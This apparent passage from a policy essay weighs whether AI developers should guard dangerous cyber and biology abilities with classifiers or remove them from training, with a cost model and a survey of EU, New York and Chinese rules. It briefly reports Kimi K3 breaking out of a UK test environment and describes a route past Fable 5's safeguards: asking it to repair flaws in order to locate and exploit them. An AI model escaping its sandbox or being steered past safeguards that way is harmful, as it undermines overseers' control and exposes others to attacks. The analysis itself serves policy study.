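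Tencent draws nearly the same line between allowed and restricted security work as Anthropic does for Opus 5. Both companies let customers look for flaws and fix them, and both try to withhold exploits, penetration testing and most work on compiled software. Anthropic enforces the line with a classifier, while Tencent tries to build it into the weights. The methods differ because the companies release their models differently, and only Anthropic can keep a classifier running.

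Hy4 is also by far the largest model in these cases for which a developer has reported filtering out offensive cyber material. Berliner Zeitung puts the Hy4 family at 770 billion parameters, over a hundred times the size of the models O'Brien and colleagues trained for their biology experiment. In Tencent's own tests, its security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, and judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Tencent has promised to release a safety report with the weights, and outsiders will then be able to try to restore what Tencent left out by fine-tuning the model.

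How easily the skill could be restored depends on which stage of training Tencent filtered. If it removed material about exploits only from later training, Hy4's pretraining data may still have included thousands of pages of it, and restoring the skill could be easy. If Tencent filtered the pretraining data too, restoring the skill should be harder, though judging from Opus 5, general programming skill would compensate for some of the missing material.

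Ding and Anderson report that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reduced cyber functions in Kimi K3.1 Pro much as Tencent did. Alibaba also scaled down the offensive abilities of its newest Qwen model and withheld the weights of the full version, although Qwen had been among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Withholding the weights lets Alibaba enforce safeguards and charge for access, so the decision could have been cautious, commercial or both. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August after running security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. Publishing weights therefore does not by itself make a developer remove a capability. Z.AI's warnings gave defenders time to repair particular flaws, but the model could still help someone look for new ones.

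The harm from a published model falls mostly on people other than the developer. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike, whose researchers said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek can't cut those users off if they run the model on their own computers, and it loses no sales to them. A purely commercial developer would have little reason to remove the model's hacking ability unless the attacks damaged its reputation or led a government to step in.

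### A rule about the capability itself

In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. A classifier changes what customers can get from a model but not what its weights can do. If the final rule applied to the weights, a developer would have to remove those capabilities before publishing the weights abroad. Alibaba's approach might also comply, depending on how the ministry treats foreign customers who use a model on Chinese servers.

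The draft could also weaken companies' incentive to remove hacking skills from their models. Ding and Anderson report that it might restrict the overseas deployment of any language model deemed "world-leading". A company whose model would be restricted anyway would gain less by removing those skills.

Ding and Anderson present the reductions as a response to this proposal, and the timing partly supports them. Moonshot and Tencent released their reduced models around or after the publication of the draft, but Z.AI published GLM-5.3 before it. Tencent also released Hy4 no more than five weeks after the ministry announced its plans, and pretraining a model of that size takes longer. If Tencent filtered the pretraining data, it therefore decided to do so before the draft appeared. It may have expected the rule or had its own reasons. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI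 employee, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point where they could do real harm.

Moonshot had another reason to act. Its earlier model, Kimi K3, broke out of a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute, and researchers said at the time that the model lacked cybersecurity controls. The new rule and this public embarrassment came within months of each other, so the change from K3 to K3.1 Pro doesn't show which mattered more.

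The Chinese government may not want companies to give up these abilities. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research group TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees the abilities as strategic assets that warrant tighter export controls. A company could obey an export rule by publishing a reduced model abroad and keeping a complete one at home. The reduction would limit one product without changing the company's abilities, as with Anthropic's omission of cyber tasks from Opus 5.

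### Two other explanations for guarding

There are two serious alternatives to the commercial explanation for removable safeguards. One is that developers believe defenders and scientists need the dangerous capability. Anthropic permits or blocks cyber work according to who is likely to benefit, and it allows work on source code because people who have the source code usually maintain it. In biology, it plans to give approved researchers access that the public does not have. A developer that sincerely wanted to help defenders would keep the capability and safeguard it even if it earned nothing from it.

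The other rival explanation is that developers doubt removal works. Anthropic's experience with the Opus models strongly supports this explanation in cybersecurity, where general progress restored much of what the company had left out. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training makes open-weight models harder to misuse and balances cost and effectiveness well. He also said that no current method can completely eliminate the risk.

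Web search strengthens these doubts. A filtered model can still use dangerous text it finds online, so the developer needs much the same classifier to screen conversations as it would without the filter. Filtering could also make the model worse at legitimate science, so even a developer with no interest in selling to vetted customers could reasonably decide against it.

Filtering the training data still protects against a user who gets past the classifier and asks a question that no easily found document answers. A developer that used both filtering and a classifier could perhaps set the classifier less strictly and interrupt fewer scientists. Nobody has published a test of that combination on a leading model, so it is unclear whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. The argument against filtering hardly applies to a model with published weights, because the developer cannot make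 anyone run the classifier.

### Which cases tell the explanations apart

Most of the exceptions fit all three explanations. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot enforce safeguards on an ability, so it might remove the ability even if it doubted that removal would work well, because it had no better option. That is a reasonable account of gpt-oss and Hy4, but it doesn't explain a developer's motives when safeguards are enforceable.

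Biology is a better test than cybersecurity of why developers guard abilities instead of removing them. If they mainly doubted that removal works, they would filter biology, where small-scale experiments have gone fairly well, and guard hacking, where omitting training data has clearly failed to prevent models from gaining the skill. Instead, Anthropic kept advanced biology in the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and blocked it for the public, and OpenAI sells a restricted model to approved biology researchers. Both companies do some filtering of training data, which may well remove the most dangerous texts. But they have kept abilities strong enough to need guarding, so doubt about removal cannot be the whole explanation. The web search argument partly explains this, since it gives even a sceptical developer a reason to build the classifier, but it doesn't explain why the companies sell access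 to the abilities the classifier blocks.

Commercial motives are harder to separate from concern for defenders and scientists, because people who need an ability are often willing to pay for it. Cases where people need an ability but can't pay would distinguish the two. Anthropic let all its customers use its models to search source code for flaws when it could have limited this to vetted security firms, which looks like a choice in favour of defenders. But the decision also removed an annoyance for programmers, who are among its most important customers, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the same choice.

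None of these developers gave up a lucrative ability that its rivals kept, which would have been the hardest case to explain commercially. Anthropic omitted cyber tasks from models that it sold alongside a stronger one, and OpenAI and Tencent limited models whose weights they gave away or planned to. Alibaba gave up the most by withholding weights that users wanted, but it could still sell access to the model. This pattern supports the commercial explanation, but it comes from only a handful of companies, most of which have faced the choice for less than a year.

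Hy4 will provide a better test once its weights are public. If outsiders find that it is good at programming and finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, even after fine-tuning, there will be less reason to doubt that removing capabilities works in cybersecurity. Developers who still kept the full ability in their hosted models would then need another reason, such as customer demand or defenders' needs. If a few days of fine-tuning make Hy4 a capable attacker, Tencent's filter will have protected the public little more than Anthropic's omission did, and there will be no classifier to back it up.

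## Comparing the two options for one developer and for society

In 2025 and 2026, developers mostly reduced a model's dangerous ability when they could not enforce safeguards on it or could still sell that ability in another model. Otherwise they kept the ability and relied on safeguards. An inequality shows when safeguards are more profitable than removal, and how much each cost would have to change to reverse that.

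### One developer's sum

Take one dangerous ability over one year, and measure every amount per 100 of revenue from the guarded model. Guarding the ability pays better than removing it if

*T* + *B* > (1 − *r*)(*M* + *F* + *E*) + *W*.

The left side is what the developer would lose by removing the ability, and the right side is what it would save. The values in the table are made up to show how the calculation works.

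| Term | What it measures | Illustrative value | What anyone has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | Revenue from vetted customers who pay for the ability | 6 | Prices, but no sales figures |
| *B* | Other revenue lost because removal makes the model weaker in general | 3 | Test scores of small models, mostly in biology |
| *M* | Classifiers and monitoring | 3 | Shares of computing cost |
| *F* | Sales lost to false positives and data retention | 1 | How often classifiers trigger, but no lost sales |
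| *E* | Expected loss from a safeguard failure | 1 | One suspension of 18 to 19 days |
| *W* | Weight security needed only because of this ability | 2 | Lists of measures, but no total cost |
| *r* | Share of *M*, *F* and *E* that a restrained model would still bear | 0.3 | Nothing |

The formula includes *r* because removing a capability rarely ends the need for protection. Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training but still built classifiers for the model. *W* is outside the bracket because it already counts only the extra security.

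With these values, the developer would lose 6 + 3 = 9 by removing the ability and save 0.7 × 5 + 2 = 5.5, so it guards the ability instead. Removal becomes the better choice when the monitoring cost *M* exceeds 8. If *M* is 10 instead of 3, for example, removal saves 0.7 × 12 + 2 = 10.4.

| Change to the example | Lost by removing | Saved by removing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5.5 | Guard |
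| Monitoring costs 10 | 9 | 10.4 | Remove |
| No vetted customers | 3 | 5.5 | Remove |
| Removal does no general harm | 6 | 5.5 | Guard, narrowly |
| Expected loss from failure is 7 | 9 | 9.7 | Remove |

An expected loss of 1 could mean a 1% yearly chance of losing a full year's revenue. A 7% chance of the same loss would make removal the better choice.

The calculation overstates the benefit of guarding because it counts revenue instead of profit. Suppose serving customers costs 40 of every 100 in sales. Then the 9 of revenue yields only 5.4 in profit, the lost sales in *F* shrink by the same proportion, and removal saves about 5.2, so the two options are nearly equal. But the calculation covers only one year, so it omits the value of being able to loosen a safeguard later. A developer that expects to sell the ability more widely next year should add that expected gain to *T*.

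The evidence is best for *M*, though the published figures are shares of computing cost and need converting. If running the model takes 40 of every 100 in revenue, a classifier that adds 5% to that cost makes *M* equal to 2, and one that adds 1% makes it 0.4. OpenAI's monitoring overhead of roughly 20% applies only to some of its work. If it applied to all customer traffic, *M* would be 8, the value at which the answer changes in this example. *M* could also rise if getting round safeguards becomes cheaper relative to building and maintaining them, and Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that this is happening.

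Outsiders largely have to guess at the other terms. Developers must know their own *T* and probably have a rough idea of *F*. They may know no more than anyone else about *B* and *r*, since learning either would require comparing a filtered frontier model with an ordinary one.

### How the sum differs between biology and hacking

In biology most of the terms are small. Few customers need advanced virology, the classifiers against weapons use little computing power, and removing the knowledge saves nothing on weight security as long as the model keeps its hacking skills. Suppose *T* is 1, *B* is 0.5, *M* is 1, *F* is 2, *E* is 1 and *W* is 0. Removal then loses 1.5 and saves (1 − *r*) × 4, so guarding is the better option only if *r* is above 0.625.

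The choice therefore depends on how much screening a filtered model would still need. Because of web search, a developer might expect to need nearly the same classifier for it. If *r* is 0.8, guarding is better, 1.5 to 0.8. If filtering made most of the screening unnecessary and *r* fell to 0.3, removal would be better, 2.8 to 1.5.

In cybersecurity the dispute is about *B*. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #173*, during the June suspension of Fable 5, that a model either can write secure code or cannot. A user could ask Fable 5 to repair a program's flaws, use the repair to identify them, and then exploit them. In his view, Anthropic could prevent this only by removing much of the model's ability to program. If he is right, removal might cost 30 of every 100 in revenue, and *M* would have to exceed 46 for removal to pay off.

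He was too pessimistic about classifiers, since Anthropic trained one that blocks the reported technique. His argument about skills is harder to dismiss, though Opus 5 is a partial counterexample. Leaving out cyber tasks seems to have weakened its exploit writing without much harm to its programming. So a developer can hold back some of the skill at a small *B*, but Opus 5 still needed safeguards. Removing less makes *B* smaller and *r* larger, so mild restraint has little downside but also little benefit.

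### When a rival drops its classifiers

A developer could also keep the ability and not guard it. In the first example, this would save the 4 that safeguards cost in monitoring and lost sales, so the developer would be worse off only if the expected loss from a failure rose from 1 to more than 5. The commercial reasons for preferring safeguards to removal can therefore also favour having no safeguards, unless failures are expensive for the developer itself.

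Companies are not obliged to keep their classifiers, and Amodei fears that this could lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its classifiers although all would do better if none did.

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell similar models, and each would earn 24 in profit before paying for safeguards. Safeguards cost each developer 4. If only one drops them, it takes customers worth 3 from the other. Each developer without safeguards also creates an expected loss of 3 for itself and 3 for its rival, because a serious attack could lead governments to restrict the whole industry. In the table, A's profit comes first.

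| | B keeps classifiers | B drops classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps classifiers** | 20, 20 | 14, 24 |
| **A drops classifiers** | 24, 14 | 18, 18 |

If B keeps its classifiers, A earns 24 by dropping its own and 20 by keeping them. If B drops them, A earns 18 by dropping its own and 14 by keeping them. Whatever B does, A gains 4 by dropping its classifiers and reduces B's earnings by 6. The same holds for B, so both drop their classifiers and earn 18 each, when they would have earned 20 each if both had kept them.

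But companies compete for years and can respond to each other. Suppose each keeps its classifiers as long as the other does and drops them for good once the other has. A company that drops its classifiers first then gains 4 for one period and loses 2 in every later period. It does better by keeping them if it values the next period more than two-thirds as much as the present one. Almost any company would meet that condition if a period were a month.

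The condition assumes that a rival notices when a company weakens its safeguards. Outside testers would discover within hours that a company had switched off its classifiers, but they might never learn that it had raised the score needed to block a request. Gradual loosening is therefore a more plausible danger than sudden removal. Cooperation is also harder among many companies, and those that publish their weights cannot run classifiers.

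The leading companies have not so far behaved as the game predicts: Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened safeguards in the summer of 2026. Their expected loss from a failure may be larger than the 3 in the example, especially after the suspension of Fable 5. Amodei thinks voluntary standards and outside verification may help, but that defence may ultimately require government action. In the example, an expected fine of more than 4 for dropping classifiers would remove the incentive to do so.

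A developer also loses more by removing the ability alone than it would if every developer removed it, because part of *B* comes from customers who would move to a rival with higher scores. If 2 of the 3 points in the example are sales of that kind, a rule that made every developer remove the ability would reduce *B* to 1. Guarding would still come out ahead, 7 to 5.5, because the developer would still lose what vetted customers pay for the ability itself. A common rule would help a single developer most where *T* is small, as it probably is in biology.

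### Harm and benefit to other people

*E* includes only the losses the developer would bear through lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation. Most of the harm from a large attack would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Even a court that held the developer fully responsible could not collect more than the company was worth. A company in this position, which economists call judgment-proof, has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

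The developer's calculation also leaves out some of the benefits. When a security firm uses a model to find a flaw in a web browser, everyone who uses the browser is safer, and hardly any of them pay the model's developer. When AI helps a gene therapy reach the clinic a year earlier, a patient who receives it gains far more than the laboratory developing it spent on AI.

To compare the options for society, let *D* be the benefits to people who don't pay the developer, and let *H* be the additional harm to outsiders from guarding the ability instead of removing it, leaving out whatever *E* already counts. Guarding is then better for everyone together if

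*T* + *B* + *D* > (1 − *r*)(*M* + *F* + *E*) + *W* + *H*.

This is a rough version. For instance, *B* should leave out sales that move to a rival, since society doesn't lose those. With the first set of values, guarding is better when *H* is less than *D* + 3.5, or 8.5 if *D* is 5.

For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, $8.50 per $100 of revenue is $4.25 billion a year. If guarding the ability instead of removing it made a $500 billion attack more likely by 0.85 percentage points a year, or about 1 in 118, the added expected harm would equal that amount. An attack that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm if each life counted as $10 million, so an increase of about 1 in 2,400 would be enough. No one can measure a yearly probability that small, so people who agree on every commercial figure can still disagree about what society should want.

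The evidence on *H* in biology is worrying but indirect. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making a weapon. Other defences are weak. In an MIT study he cites, 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He also expects little from purely defensive biology, because he thinks attackers have the advantage. He thinks the best objection is that the people who most want to cause mass death may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, but he considers this too flimsy to rely on.

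If one company removes a dangerous ability from its models, this prevents harm only while attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025. If that gap persists, a closed developer that removes an ability protects the public for several months, or longer if open-weight developers remove it too. That time can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software or governments use it to require screening of orders for genetic material. But removing hacking skills would also make the developer's models less useful to those defenders.

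For society, the case for keeping a dangerous capability behind safeguards is stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders use the same skills as attackers and their work protects many others. The case for removing the capability is stronger in biology, because a single failure could be far worse and most people have no use for the dangerous knowledge. A company weighing only its own gains and losses does not reliably reach the same conclusions. In biology, both are small for the company, so it may keep the knowledge behind safeguards for a modest commercial benefit, even though the stakes for everyone else are enormous.

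### Rules about abilities and rules about remaining risk

Governments can change the developer's calculation by imposing duties based on either what a model can do or the risk that remains after safeguards. A rule based on capability applies however good the safeguards are, so a developer that keeps the ability must add the cost of complying, *R*, to the cost of guarding it. In the first example, removal is the better choice if *R* is above 3.5. Under a rule based on remaining risk, a developer with good enough safeguards avoids the penalty, so it has less reason to remove the ability.

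Rules that limit a model's capabilities are easier to check, since an inspector can test the model with its safeguards off. But they withhold useful abilities from defenders and scientists who would not misuse them. Rules that limit the risk remaining after safeguards keep those abilities available, but inspectors have to judge how well a classifier will withstand attacks not yet invented, and the developer can change the classifier after the inspection.

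The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines the two. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this group. A leading developer would therefore not escape the duties by filtering virology out of its training data. The people who drafted the code's safety chapter expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website.

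CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice requires companies to define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do. Companies choose how much risk is acceptable, but they cannot change that level just before a release, and they may release a model only when all the systemic risks are acceptable. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists filtering training data, changing a model's behaviour and staging access to it as examples of suitable measures, so a developer can meet the code with either removable safeguards or permanent limits.

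The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) slightly favours safeguards, because signatories recognise the value of targeted methods that address risks "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", though very precise filtering would also fit that description. The fixed tiers reduce one commercial advantage of safeguards, since a company cannot simply decide to tolerate more risk when a rival releases a stronger model.

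The original version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as death or serious injury to 100 people. The state later replaced this rule. It concerned the risk that remained after safeguards, so strong safeguards could have satisfied it. But when a criminal caused the harm, part of the legal test was whether the developer could reasonably have prevented it through "alternative design". State lawyers might have argued that a filtered model was such a design, which would have pushed developers to remove dangerous capabilities wherever filtering was cheap. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as court orders. An order blocking a release could have cost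 a developer far more than the fine.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

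The current text, published by the New York State Senate, does not ban releasing a risky model. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its most extensive requirements apply to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework that covers their own capability thresholds, their measures to reduce risk, and the security of unreleased weights. As in Europe, removing one ability from a model does not exempt a company from the law.

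The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.006% of revenue, too little to affect its cost-benefit calculation. The law also gives members of the public no right to sue over violations, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

The law therefore barely changes the choice between safeguards and removal. It may have more effect on what companies promise. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a cautious lawyer might advise against including a firm commitment to permanent limits. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which would make some decisions to loosen safeguards easier for outsiders to see. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced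 a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, so the state may enforce these duties actively.

China's draft export ban gives developers the strongest reason to remove capabilities, but only for some products. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) distinguishes technology that companies could not export from technology that would need a licence. The banned attack tools would include AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, once it meets set thresholds. AI that finds software flaws would need a licence once it reached certain benchmark scores. A developer sending weights abroad could satisfy the ban by removing the banned capabilities, but not by adding a classifier. Even a model like Tencent's Hy4 might need a licence, though, if it were good enough at finding flaws.

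For technology in the licensed category, the draft also lets companies avoid the controls without removing capabilities. The ministry considers the controls to cover running a model on computers abroad, but not access through an API or app. A company can therefore keep the weights in China, put safeguards on the model and sell access to foreigners. The exemption is for models in this category, so it may not extend to attack tools on the banned list. The draft pushes companies that publish weights towards removing capabilities, but it also gives them a reason to stop publishing and use safeguards instead.

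The ministry's purposes go beyond public safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) divides the proposals into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect state security, and puts the cyber controls in the second group. An export rule does not cover domestic sales, so some of the harm to third parties would remain.

The rules were still a proposal on December 3, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Technology that is already public, for example through open-source release, would be exempt. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush to release models above the draft's size and computing power limits before the rules become final. Since October 16, companies have had to register certain exports of the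 listed technologies. The registration form covers exports without a contract, which may be meant to capture the publication of weights. If registration does not slow companies down, the draft could lead them to publish strong models sooner, with whatever abilities those models already have.
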